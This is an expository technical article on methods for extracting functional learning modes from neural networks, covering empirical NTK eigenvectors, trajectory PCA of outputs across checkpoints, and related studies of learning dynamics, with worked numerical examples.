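# Methods for extracting functional learning modes from trained networks and checkpoints

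## What is a functional learning mode?

A functional learning mode is a pattern of values over a set of inputs along which a neural network's outputs or losses change together. This can happen during training or when a researcher slightly perturbs the weights of a trained network. Suppose a language model gets better at closing quotation marks in a thousand passages over the same stretch of training, while its other predictions stay the same. A list with a high value for each of those passages and zero for every other passage is a mode. Researchers extract modes to find out what a network has learned, and in what order, without first guessing which internal parts to inspect.

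A neural network computes an output f(x; θ) from an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, and its weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large language model has billions of weights. Training changes the weights in many steps to lower the loss, a number that is small when the output is close to what the trainer wants. The basic method, gradient descent, finds the direction in which the loss increases fastest (the gradient) and moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount proportional to a learning rate η. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

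Most accounts of a training run show a single curve, the loss averaged over many inputs, which can stay flat while the loss on one input falls and the loss on another rises. To study modes, researchers instead record the output or the loss separately for each input in a probe set, a fixed list of N inputs. The loss on a single input is called its per-example loss. If the network has one output number per input, each checkpoint gives a list of N numbers, which is a point in an N-dimensional space. Training traces a path through that space, and a mode is a direction in it. A language model outputs a score for every word in its vocabulary, so its list is longer, with one entry for each pair of input and word.

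Two tools from linear algebra find such directions. Multiplying a vector by a square matrix usually changes the vector's direction. An eigenvector of the matrix stays on the same line and is only scaled, by a factor called its eigenvalue. A symmetric N-by-N matrix has N eigenvectors at right angles to one another, so any list of N values can be written as a sum of multiples of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) applies eigenvectors to data. Given many measurements of the same N quantities, it subtracts the average, computes the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of quantities varies together, and finds that matrix's eigenvectors. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction along which the measurements vary most.

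### Modes, neurons and circuits

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, usually starts from the network's parts. A neuron is a single unit, an activation direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a step of a computation. A mode's entries correspond to inputs, so unlike these parts, it has no location in the network. One mode may depend on weights in every layer, and one circuit may contribute to several modes.

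The two kinds of description can still be compared, because running the network on the probe set also gives one number per input for each neuron. Lin (2025) uses this in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, where each mode assigns a number to each data point. Lin can therefore compute how closely a mode agrees with a human-readable property of the same data points, such as whether the next word is a verb.

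*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) gives a formal definition. Xu trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on arithmetic modulo 97, found the few directions in weight space that dominated each window of twenty consecutive updates, and shifted the weights slightly along one of them. Xu defines the functional mode as the function that assigns to each pair of numbers (a, b) the squared size of the resulting change in the network's internal state. These directions were not concentrated in single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. By Xu's measure, one head held about 0.14 of a leading direction, and an even spread over the eight heads would give 0.125. The change in internal state was also diffuse, with an effective rank of about 40 out of 128 dimensions. As a function of the inputs,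 however, the change had a simple pattern for addition and multiplication. One limitation of this definition is that squaring discards the sign, so the mode shows which inputs produce a large change but not whether two inputs produce changes in the same direction.

Honarvar (2026) uses "mode" differently in *Mode Dynamics*, to mean a direction in weight space. Honarvar extracts the leading directions of the weight changes between successive checkpoints, then computes how a small movement along each direction changes the outputs. Only this change in outputs, a list of values over inputs, is a functional mode in the sense defined above.

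### The linearised learning equation

Derivatives connect the weights to the modes. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the probe set with respect to its weights, with one row per input and one column per weight. To first order, a small weight change δ changes the outputs by Jδ. Multiplying the Jacobian by its transpose gives a matrix with one row and one column per input:

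K = J Jᵀ

The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, is a matrix whose entry for two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. The entry measures how much a weight change that alters one output also alters the other. If it is zero, a training step on one input doesn't change the output on the other. If it is large and positive, the two outputs rise together. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel. "Empirical" means that it is computed at the actual weights of a finite network, rather than for an idealised, infinitely wide one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the matrix depends on the chosen inputs, the current weights and how the network is parameterised.

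Suppose the probe set is the training set and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Let r be the list of errors, outputs minus targets.

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is Jᵀr, so one step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηJᵀr.
2. This weight change alters the outputs, and with them the errors, by −ηJJᵀr, which is −ηKr.
3. When the steps are small enough to treat training as a continuous flow in time t, the errors obey dr/dt = −ηKr.
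4. Split r into its components along the eigenvectors of K. Multiplying by K scales component i by its eigenvalue λᵢ and does nothing else, so if K stays constant the component at time t is its starting value times exp(−ηλᵢt).

The error along each eigenvector shrinks independently at its own rate, and the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) derive this result for the same loss in their survey *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Jacot and colleagues average the loss over the N inputs, which divides every eigenvalue by N, so learning speeds from the two papers can be compared only after correcting for this factor. Step 3 is also an approximation. Each step of real gradient descent multiplies component i by 1 − ηλᵢ, and the exponential is close to this only while ηλᵢ is well below 1. With other losses, the kernel still carries the effect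 of each step from one input to another, but the decay is no longer a plain exponential.

Speeds can differ widely. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvectors for 512 images of handwritten digits in a network with 10,000 neurons per layer. The first eigenvalue was 0.0457, about 42 times the second, which was 0.00108. The first eigenvector was almost constant over the images, so the network could learn to raise or lower all its outputs together faster than it could learn anything else.

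### A two-input example

Take a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and two inputs, A and B. Its output on A is (3w₁ + w₂)/√8 and its output on B is (w₁ + 3w₂)/√8. The gradients are the coefficients, and their dot products give the kernel

K = [[1.25, 0.75], [0.75, 1.25]]

One eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2. Along this shared mode both outputs rise or fall together. The other is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.5, and along this difference mode one output rises while the other falls. Let the target be √2 on A and 0 on B, which is exactly one unit of each mode. Both weights start at zero, so both outputs do too. With η = 1 the outputs follow

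output on A = [(1 − exp(−2t)) + (1 − exp(−t/2))]/√2

output on B = [(1 − exp(−2t)) − (1 − exp(−t/2))]/√2

| Time t | Shared mode learned | Difference mode learned | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

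The output on B starts and ends at the right value, but rises to about 0.33 near t = 1. At the start only A has an error, but the weight change that raises the output on A also raises the output on B, because the two gradients overlap. By t = 1 the network has learned 86 per cent of the shared mode and 39 per cent of the slower difference mode. As it learns the rest of the difference mode, the output on A rises further and the output on B falls back.

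The total loss doesn't show this detour, because it falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.19 at t = 1. Only a per-example curve shows the loss on B rising from 0 to 0.056 and returning to 0. Time in the example is continuous, so η = 1 only sets the unit of time. A discrete step with η = 1 would multiply the error along the shared mode by 1 − 2 = −1, and the network would overshoot back and forth forever.

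### When the equation holds

In the two-weight network the kernel is constant because the outputs are linear in the weights, and Golikov and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent. In an ordinary network the derivatives change as the weights change, so the kernel changes too. Step 4 of the derivation then no longer holds, but step 3 does, because at every instant the errors change according to the kernel at that instant.

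Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel does stay constant throughout training in one limit, where the layers become infinitely wide and the weights are scaled in a particular way. Each weight then hardly moves, but the tiny movements together still change the outputs. This is usually called the lazy regime. Jacot and colleagues also tested finite widths by choosing a target that differed from the initial outputs only along the second eigenvector. In theory, the outputs should move to such a target in a straight line. Networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer all strayed from the line, though the wider ones strayed less. The narrower networks also learned faster than the theory predicts, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

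*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reported excellent agreement between finite networks of practical size and their linearised versions, across several architectures and losses. Proofs require much wider networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check a convergence theorem for two-layer networks. The theorem requires between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion neurons for a training set of 16 inputs, and over 10 quadrillion for 32. These widths are sufficient but not necessary. Narrower networks may still follow the equation, but this theorem offers no guarantee for any network that anyone could build.

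Other evidence supports the claim that trained networks depart from the lazy limit. Golikov and colleagues show that, under the weight scaling practitioners normally use, the kernel keeps changing even at infinite width. They also describe measurements by Fort and colleagues on a realistic network, in which the kernel changed rapidly early in training and was nearly constant later. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) likewise write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit, and that outside it the kernel evolves towards the function the network has to learn.

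Honarvar tested the point on small networks fitting a sine curve. Multiplying the recorded weight movements by the Jacobian of each successive checkpoint reproduced the networks' outputs almost perfectly. Ten weight directions gave an R² (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.998 after 20,000 epochs, averaged over 15 runs. The fit got progressively worse when the same weight movements were multiplied by the Jacobian of the untrained network instead. A separate network, linearised at the start and trained in that form, still predicted the sine function well. A linear model can therefore learn much the same function as the real network, even if the real network learned it differently.

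For a trained network, then, the eigenvalues describe how small weight changes affect the outputs, not what the network learned and when. Each eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue λ pairs with a direction in weight space, and a small step of length ε along that direction changes the outputs by ε√λ times the eigenvector. In the two-weight network, a step of length 1 that raises both weights equally raises both outputs by 1, while one that moves the weights in opposite directions by equal amounts changes the outputs by only 0.5 and −0.5. The leading eigenvectors are thus the output patterns that small weight changes alter most. Whether a person would also recognise these patterns is an empirical question, so Lin presents the idea as a conjecture that the theory motivates but does not prove.

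### What each method needs and observes

Four families of methods look for modes. They differ in whether they need one checkpoint or many, and in what they record.

| Method | Checkpoints | What it observes | What comes out as a mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNTK eigenvectors | One | Gradients of the outputs | A pattern of outputs that small weight changes alter strongly |
| Trajectory PCA (PCA of outputs across checkpoints) | Many | Outputs | A pattern along which the outputs varied most during training |
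| Per-example loss curves | Many | Losses | A group of examples whose losses changed at the same times |
| Susceptibilities and related analyses | One | Responses to perturbation | A group of examples that respond alike |

The perturbation methods need only one saved checkpoint. They sample many sets of weights close to it and record how the losses vary across these sets.

In the two-input network, these choices can change how many modes we find. If we change its target to 1 on both A and B, training moves the outputs only along the shared mode, and trajectory PCA finds one direction no matter how many checkpoints it uses. The kernel still has two eigenvectors because it depends on which output changes the weights make possible, not on which ones this target requires. A mode can therefore appear in the kernel but not in the training record without an error in either method.

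Recording squared losses instead of outputs also discards the sign of each error. The loss on B is the same whether its output is 0.33 too high or 0.33 too low, so two examples whose losses rise together may have outputs moving in opposite directions.

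## What do the eigenvectors of a trained network's tangent kernel represent?

The tangent kernel of most real networks changes during training, so the theory for a constant kernel doesn't cover the whole run. Researchers can still compute the kernel at the final checkpoint and check whether its eigenvectors match anything the network has learned.

### From theory to conjecture

Suppose the kernel is constant, the outputs start at zero, and the network trains on squared error until it fits its training data. Its output on any input x is then

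f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X is the list of training inputs, y is the list of their targets, and K(x, X) is the row of kernel entries between x and each training input. Statisticians call this formula kernel regression. The empirical NTK hypothesis is that the formula gives roughly the right function even for a network whose kernel did change, as long as K is the kernel at the end of training.

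In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) found conditions under which the hypothesis holds. In some networks, the kernel's eigenvectors settle while the kernel is still small and the loss has hardly fallen. After that, the kernel grows only in overall scale. They call this silent alignment. The kernel at time t is then g(t)K, where K is fixed and g(t) is a growing number. The error along eigenvector i is multiplied by exp(−ηλᵢG(t)), where G(t) is the area under g up to time t. This is the constant-kernel result with t replaced by G(t), so the network ends at the same function as it would if the kernel stayed constant at K. The effect appeared in networks that started from small weights and trained on whitened data, whose features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It could be weaker on data that isn't whitened, which includes most real datasets.

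*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that the kernel changes rapidly early in training, which makes the kernel of an untrained network a poor guide to the trained network. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) reported that the kernel became better aligned with the task during training. This suggests that the final kernel holds information the initial one lacked, but the hypothesis remained uncertain because better alignment doesn't show that the kernel reproduces the whole function.

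Lin's conjecture is about the leading eigenvectors themselves. Kernel regression uses all the eigenvectors together, so it could reproduce a network accurately even if no single eigenvector meant anything to a person. It could also fail on a network where several eigenvectors match recognisable properties of the inputs. Evidence for or against the hypothesis therefore doesn't settle the conjecture.

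### How the kernel changes during training

If the kernel keeps changing, its eigenvectors depend on which checkpoint we choose. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the kernel changed in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the kernels at pairs of checkpoints, using one minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices as the distance. Neighbouring kernels were far apart early in training. Later the distance fell to a low level, but not to zero. When they used the kernel at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 as a reference, later kernels first moved away from it and then stayed at a nearly constant distance. The kernel was still changing, but only within a narrow cone of directions.

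To test whether the remaining change was useful, they also trained a network normally up to a chosen step, then switched to linearised training, which freezes the kernel, until step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after step 2,000. Late changes in the kernel therefore still improve the network. Eigenvectors from two late checkpoints may be similar, but we can't assume they are the same.

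In *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025) trained small networks to recover a function that describes the momentum of particles inside the proton. This test is more direct because they generated the training data from a known version of the function. Early in training, the kernel changed by as much as 6 per cent from one step to the next, and it stabilised after about 20,000 epochs. Meanwhile, the third, fourth and fifth eigenvalues grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

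Chiefa and colleagues then computed how much of the known function lay outside the span of the leading eigenvectors. Early in training, adding more eigenvectors made little difference. As the kernel stabilised, the part left out by the first six or seven dropped sharply and stayed low, while the part left out by the first four or five grew. (A figure caption in the same paper gives four as enough.) So in this case, training moved the learned function into the leading eigenvectors. But these were small networks fitting a function of one variable, where a few smooth curves can describe almost any plausible answer.

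### Three versions of the kernel

A network with C outputs has C gradients for each input, so the full kernel has an entry for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs. Lin reduces it to an ordinary matrix in two ways, and either can be combined with a restriction to one layer:

- The per-class kernel keeps only one output. It has N rows for N inputs, and each eigenvector assigns one value to each input.
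- The flattened kernel keeps all the outputs and has N × C rows. Each eigenvector assigns a value to every pair of input and output, so it can describe a change that raises one word's score and lowers another's.
- The layerwise kernel uses only the gradients with respect to one layer's weights. It can be per-class or flattened.

Layerwise kernels are useful because gradient sizes can differ between layers by orders of magnitude. When they do, the layer with the largest gradients determines the leading eigenvectors of a kernel over all the weights. Lin encountered this problem in a small transformer trained on modular addition, one of two networks in which the leading eigenvectors matched a known algorithm.

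A layerwise kernel also has a simple structure. The gradient for a weight matrix depends on the activations that enter the matrix and on how sensitive the network's output is to the values the matrix produces. At a single text position, the kernel entry for two inputs is the similarity of their incoming activations times the similarity of their sensitivities. For longer passages, the entry sums these products over pairs of positions, one from each input.

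For the last matrix in a transformer, which turns the final internal state into word scores, the sensitivity is the same for every input. The kernel for each class therefore contains only the similarities between activations, and its eigenvectors are the ones that PCA would find on the final activations without subtracting the average. In earlier layers the sensitivities differ between inputs, so two inputs get a large kernel entry only if their activations are similar and affect the output in similar ways.

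### Scoring a new input

An eigenvector ψ is a list of values on the probe set, but Lin gives a formula that extends it to any other input x:

F(x) = Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ) K(xᵢ, x)

Each probe input contributes its value, weighted by the inner product of its gradient with the gradient at x. For an input already in the probe set, the formula gives its original value times the eigenvalue, so dividing by the eigenvalue puts the values for new and old inputs on the same scale.

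We can add a third input, C, to the earlier example of a network with two weights. The network's output on C is (2w₁ + 2w₂)/√8, and C's kernel entries with A and B are both 1. C's score is 2/√2, or about 1.41, on the shared mode, (1, 1)/√2, and zero on the difference mode, (1, −1)/√2. The second score is zero because the output on C depends equally on both weights, so a weight change that moves the outputs on A and B by equal amounts in opposite directions doesn't change the output on C.

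The sum also equals the dot product of the new input's gradient with a fixed direction in weight space, Jᵀψ. A researcher who stores this direction can score a new input by computing one gradient, without comparing the input to the probe set.

### Grammar in a small language model

Lin tested the conjecture on Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model with 18 layers. The probe set had 1,024 passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each of eight parts of speech, Lin chose 128 passages where both the real next word and the model's prediction belonged to that part of speech. An automatic tagger added six more labels for the predicted word, such as past tense or plural.

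For each layer, Lin computed the 25 leading eigenvectors of a flattened, layerwise kernel. The kernel covered the output weights of the layer's MLP, a block of neurons that adds its result to the residual stream, the model's running internal state. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the flattened kernel would have about 268 million rows. To avoid this, Lin used gradients of the 640-dimensional final internal state and an iterative method that never stores the matrix. The eigenvectors of this smaller problem map exactly onto those of the full one. Each eigenvector gave 640 numbers per passage, which Lin reduced to one score by keeping the pattern that accounted for most of their size.

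The comparison method was PCA on the residual stream, also with 25 directions per layer. Lin measured agreement with each label by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the label scores higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Property of the predicted next word | Best eNTK eigenvector | Best activation PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
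| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Conjunction | 0.850 | 0.797 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Proper noun | 0.943 | 0.922 |
| Punctuation | 0.889 | 0.864 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Singular | 0.806 | 0.732 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Finite verb | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |

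The kernel eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 labels, and their average advantage across all 14 was 0.034. The best eigenvectors all came from the later layers.

Lin also read the passages with the highest scores on three of the eigenvectors. On one, all 20 passages stopped just before a verb in its base form, after words such as "started to" or "couldn't". On another, 19 of the 20 stopped before a common noun, and the last stopped before the name "Girl". The passages in each group shared the grammar of the next word, though the stories were about different things, including lost dogs, kites and a visit to the doctor.

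### How fair was the comparison?

For each label, Lin picked the best of 450 directions, 25 in each of 18 layers, and could flip the sign of each one. Picking from so many would inflate the score if the same passages were used for choosing and testing, so Lin chose the direction on a random half of the passages and reported its score on the other half. Lin also chose from the same number of PCA directions. The experiment shows that a matching eigenvector exists, but Lin used the labels to find it, and a researcher without labels would have to read examples instead.

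Chance could still explain the gap on a single label. The test half contains about 64 passages for each part of speech, and a standard formula gives an AUROC of 0.85 a standard error of about 0.03 at that size. Testing both methods on the same passages removes some of this noise. Lin got stronger evidence by redrawing the passages three times. PCA did better on 0 of 14, 3 of 14 and 2 of 13 labels in these draws. Including the original draw, the kernel eigenvectors did better in 49 of 55 comparisons. The advantage is unlikely to be an accident of one set of passages, although all four draws used the same model and collection of stories.

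The labels may favour the kernel, because they describe the word the model is about to predict and the kernel is computed from gradients of the scores for that word. Even in an early layer, the kernel reflects how activations will affect the prediction, whereas PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary, whether or not that variation affects the next word. The PCA baseline also had access to information about the prediction, since it included the last layers, where the residual stream almost determines the next word. But a fairer test would also include properties that don't decide the next word, such as whether a character in the story is sad.

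The two methods also used different activations. The kernel depends on activations inside the MLP, while Lin ran PCA on the residual stream. Running PCA on the MLP activations would show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of activations and how much from the sensitivities.

Lin didn't compare the kernel with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lin's reasons were that about 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train one, and that working with a small probe set is an advantage of the kernel method. That is a fair point about data requirements, but an autoencoder trained on much more text could still be applied to the same passages, so we don't know which method recovers grammar better. Lin also didn't test whether changing the weights along an eigenvector changes the model's grammar.

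### Robust features and shortcuts in images

Earlier work on images asked which eigenvectors make a classifier fragile. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for a person to notice that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, traced this weakness to particular parts of the kernel regression formula. Written with the scores Fᵢ(x) defined above, the formula is

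f(x) = Σᵢ (ψᵢ · y / λᵢ) Fᵢ(x)

so the prediction is a sum of separate terms, one for each eigenvector. Tsilivis and Kempe call each term a feature and treat it as a small classifier. A feature is useful if its sign predicts the class better than guessing the most common class. It is robust if its sign stays correct on a reasonable share of images under every small change an attacker could make. A feature can be useful without being robust.

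Tsilivis and Kempe found that robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so a wide network would learn them first. The leading features also looked similar across different architectures. Keeping only the robust features of a standard model was not enough to make a robust classifier. These results use the kernels of infinitely wide networks, so they describe an architecture and a dataset rather than a set of trained weights. In ordinary networks trained on adversarial examples, they found that the kernel changed much faster than in standard training, gave more weight to robust features and stabilized sooner.

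A large eigenvalue doesn't make a feature a good one to rely on. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied shortcuts, which are properties that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can do well in training by looking at the background. (An eigenfunction is an eigenvector extended from a list of inputs to a continuous range of them.)

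Lim and colleagues worked out a simple case, a linear network whose inputs form clusters. Let πₖ be the share of the data in cluster k, mₖ the length of the cluster's average input, and s the average variance within clusters. When the cluster averages are at right angles, each has its own eigenfunction, with eigenvalue

λₖ = s + πₖmₖ²

and the size of its weight in the trained network is

wₖ = πₖmₖ / (s + πₖmₖ²)

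The eigenvalue and the weight after training both increase with the size of the cluster. For example, if one cluster has 45 per cent of the data and another has 5 per cent, with m = 1 for both and s = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15, so the network learns the larger cluster's feature almost four times as fast. After training, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the larger cluster still has more influence. In this model, the imbalance after training comes from differences among the examples within each cluster. Without those differences, s would be zero and both weights would be 1.

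Lim and colleagues mapped which pixels each feature depended on in small convolutional networks. In Waterbirds, the features with large eigenvalues depended on the background. In a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, they depended more on the background or the edges of the face than on the hair. Lim and colleagues also report that in ResNet-18, the top eigenfunctions aligned better with the shortcut labels than with the correct labels, although the shortcut labels predicted the class less well.

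This is compatible with what Tsilivis and Kempe found. Tiny changes to the pixels won't hide a stretch of water that fills much of a photograph, so water can be a robust feature and still lead to the wrong answer for a duck on a lawn. The leading eigenvectors can show which features are easy for a network to use, but a person still has to judge whether the network should use them.

### Learning in the spectral tail

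These studies all concentrate on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found that much of training takes place further down the list. They measure which part of the spectrum is currently reducing the loss with a number called the spectral position:

spectral position = Σₖ γₖ² pₖ

Here pₖ is eigenvalue k divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, and γₖ² is the share of the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs that lies along eigenvector k. The result is an average of the normalised eigenvalues, weighted towards directions in which the network still has something to learn. Nikolaou and colleagues obtain it from the sizes of gradients, without computing eigenvectors.

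In the two-weight network the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so the normalised values are 0.8 and 0.2. At the start the squared error is split equally between the two modes, and the spectral position is 0.5. By t = 1 the network has learned most of the shared mode, so about 95 per cent of the remaining squared error lies along the difference mode and the position has fallen to 0.23. It then approaches 0.2. The eigenvalues are constant in this example, so the position falls only because the network learns the shared mode faster than the difference mode.

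Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of several sizes on short stories and on predicting the next pixel of an image. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in smaller models but kept falling in larger ones. They define spectral reach as the ability to keep learning from modes with small eigenvalues, and suggest that it helps explain why larger models achieve lower losses.

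The next experiment tested whether learned internal features contribute to this. Only the last layer was trained, on top of frozen layers that were either random or taken from a trained model. The position was lower with the trained layers at every model size. When the whole network was trained, the sum of the eigenvalues also grew, which offset roughly a factor of ten of the slowdown that comes with learning from weaker modes.

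The comparison between model sizes is harder to interpret than the fall within a single run. If n eigenvalues are all equal, the spectral position is 1/n wherever the error lies, so a larger model could have a lower position just because its eigenvalues are spread more evenly. Nikolaou and colleagues did test another explanation, that wider models change their internal features by a different amount. They repeated the image experiments with a weight scaling designed to keep that amount the same, and the order of the model sizes didn't change. They acknowledge that establishing the mechanism would require experiments that alter the spectrum directly.

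Their results imply a limit on what a short list of leading eigenvectors, such as Lin's 25 per layer, can cover. If a model learns mainly modes with small eigenvalues late in training, such a list could miss much of what the model learns last, and perhaps much of what a larger model learns that a smaller one doesn't.

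## What do principal components of outputs across checkpoints recover?

Trajectory PCA uses the outputs recorded throughout a training run to look for modes, whereas kernel eigenvectors come from a single checkpoint. Amadei and colleagues introduced the technique in 1993 to study how proteins move, and neuroscientists have used it on recordings of brain activity.

### From checkpoints to components

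1. Run every checkpoint on the same probe set.
2. Flatten each checkpoint's outputs into one row. T checkpoints with P output numbers each give a matrix F with T rows and P columns.
3. Centre the matrix by subtracting each column's average from that column.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes F as UΛVᵀ. The columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the columns of U. Λ holds the singular values, which are never negative, in decreasing order.
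5. Multiply F by the first two columns of V. This gives two coordinates per checkpoint, which can be plotted and joined in order of time.

Each column of V, called a loading vector, is a functional mode because it has one value for each probe output. A checkpoint's score on that mode, an entry of FV, measures how far its outputs were from the average across checkpoints in that direction. The loadings show which outputs changed together, and the scores show when. A component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all squared singular values. The rows of F can also hold per-token losses or probabilities instead of raw output scores, and this choice can change the components.

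We can apply this to the two-input network from earlier, using the five times in its table as checkpoints. The first component (PC1) has loadings of 0.99 on A and 0.11 on B and explains 94 per cent of the variance. The second (PC2) has loadings of −0.11 on A and 0.99 on B and explains the rest.

| Time t | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
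| 2 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.51 | −0.16 |

PC1 is nearly the output on A, which rises throughout training. PC2 is nearly the output on B, which overshoots and then falls back. Neither is an eigenvector of the kernel, because PCA mixes the shared mode with the difference mode.

If we analyse two runs separately, they get different axes and we can't compare their plots. Joint trajectory PCA stacks the matrices of several runs vertically, centres the combined matrix, and computes a single SVD. All the runs must use the same probe set so that the columns match. Each run then traces its own path on shared axes. We can also plot a function that no network produced by evaluating it on the probe set and projecting the resulting row onto the same axes.

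### Networks that approach one solution and turn to another

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the joint version in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences of 16 examples. Each sequence has one hidden task t, a list of eight coefficients. Each example pairs a list x of eight random numbers with a number y, equal to t · x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier examples.

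Each run drew its tasks from a fixed list of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, except for one run that drew a new task for every sequence. Two known predictors are natural solutions. Both estimate t from the earlier examples and multiply the estimate by the new x.

- **Ridge regression** estimates t as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the earlier inputs, Y the earlier answers, and I is the identity matrix. It doesn't depend on the training list, so it also works on new tasks. It is the best possible predictor when the supply of tasks is unlimited.
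- **dMMSE** (discrete minimum mean squared error) takes a weighted average of the M training tasks. The weight of a task is proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of squared errors that the task would make on the earlier examples. This is the best possible predictor for the M training tasks, but a network can only imitate it by memorising them in some form.

Carroll and colleagues built the probe set from 512 sequences of the first task, which was the same in every list. Each sequence has 16 predictions, so each row has 8,192 numbers. They trained 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million weights, from the same starting point for 150,000 steps. They took 2,203 checkpoints from each run, for 52,872 rows in all. They left ridge and dMMSE out of the PCA and projected them onto its axes afterwards.

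| Number of training tasks M | Path on the shared axes | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Directly towards dMMSE | Close to dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Increasingly bent towards ridge, then turning to dMMSE | Close to dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge, then partly away | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Directly towards ridge | Close to ridge |

Carroll and colleagues call the bend "transient ridge". For a while, the networks in the 16-to-128 range predict like a general method, then specialise in the tasks they were trained on. Panwar and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when the loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. The joint PCA showed a matching change in the predictions for a familiar task.

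PC1 correlated strongly with the loss on the probe sequences, so it mostly tracks overall progress. PC2 correlated with the difference between ridge and dMMSE, and its largest average loadings were on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in a sequence. This makes sense because information about which tasks are possible helps most when the network has seen only a few examples. Later in the sequence, the examples nearly determine the task, so the two predictors give similar outputs.

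The first two components explained only 27.5 per cent of the variance, so two functions can look close together in the plot and still differ greatly in other directions. To check for this, Carroll and colleagues also measured each network's distance from the two predictors using all the outputs. They didn't examine the internal mechanism, so even a close match on all the outputs wouldn't show that the network computes its predictions the same way as ridge regression.

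### Why a random walk also seems to turn

A bend in a PCA plot can appear even when the path has no structure. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves this for random walks. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost at right angles to one another. With steps of length 1, the dot product of the positions at times s and t is then approximately the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t.

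PCA can compute the scores from these dot products alone. They are nearly the same for every such walk, so every walk gives nearly the same plot. For a walk of n steps, the score on component k follows a cosine,

cos(πkt/n)

and the component explains a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance. PC1 therefore explains 61 per cent, PC2 explains 15 per cent and PC3 explains 7 per cent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formula on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The walk moved in a new direction at every step, but PCA made it look almost two-dimensional.

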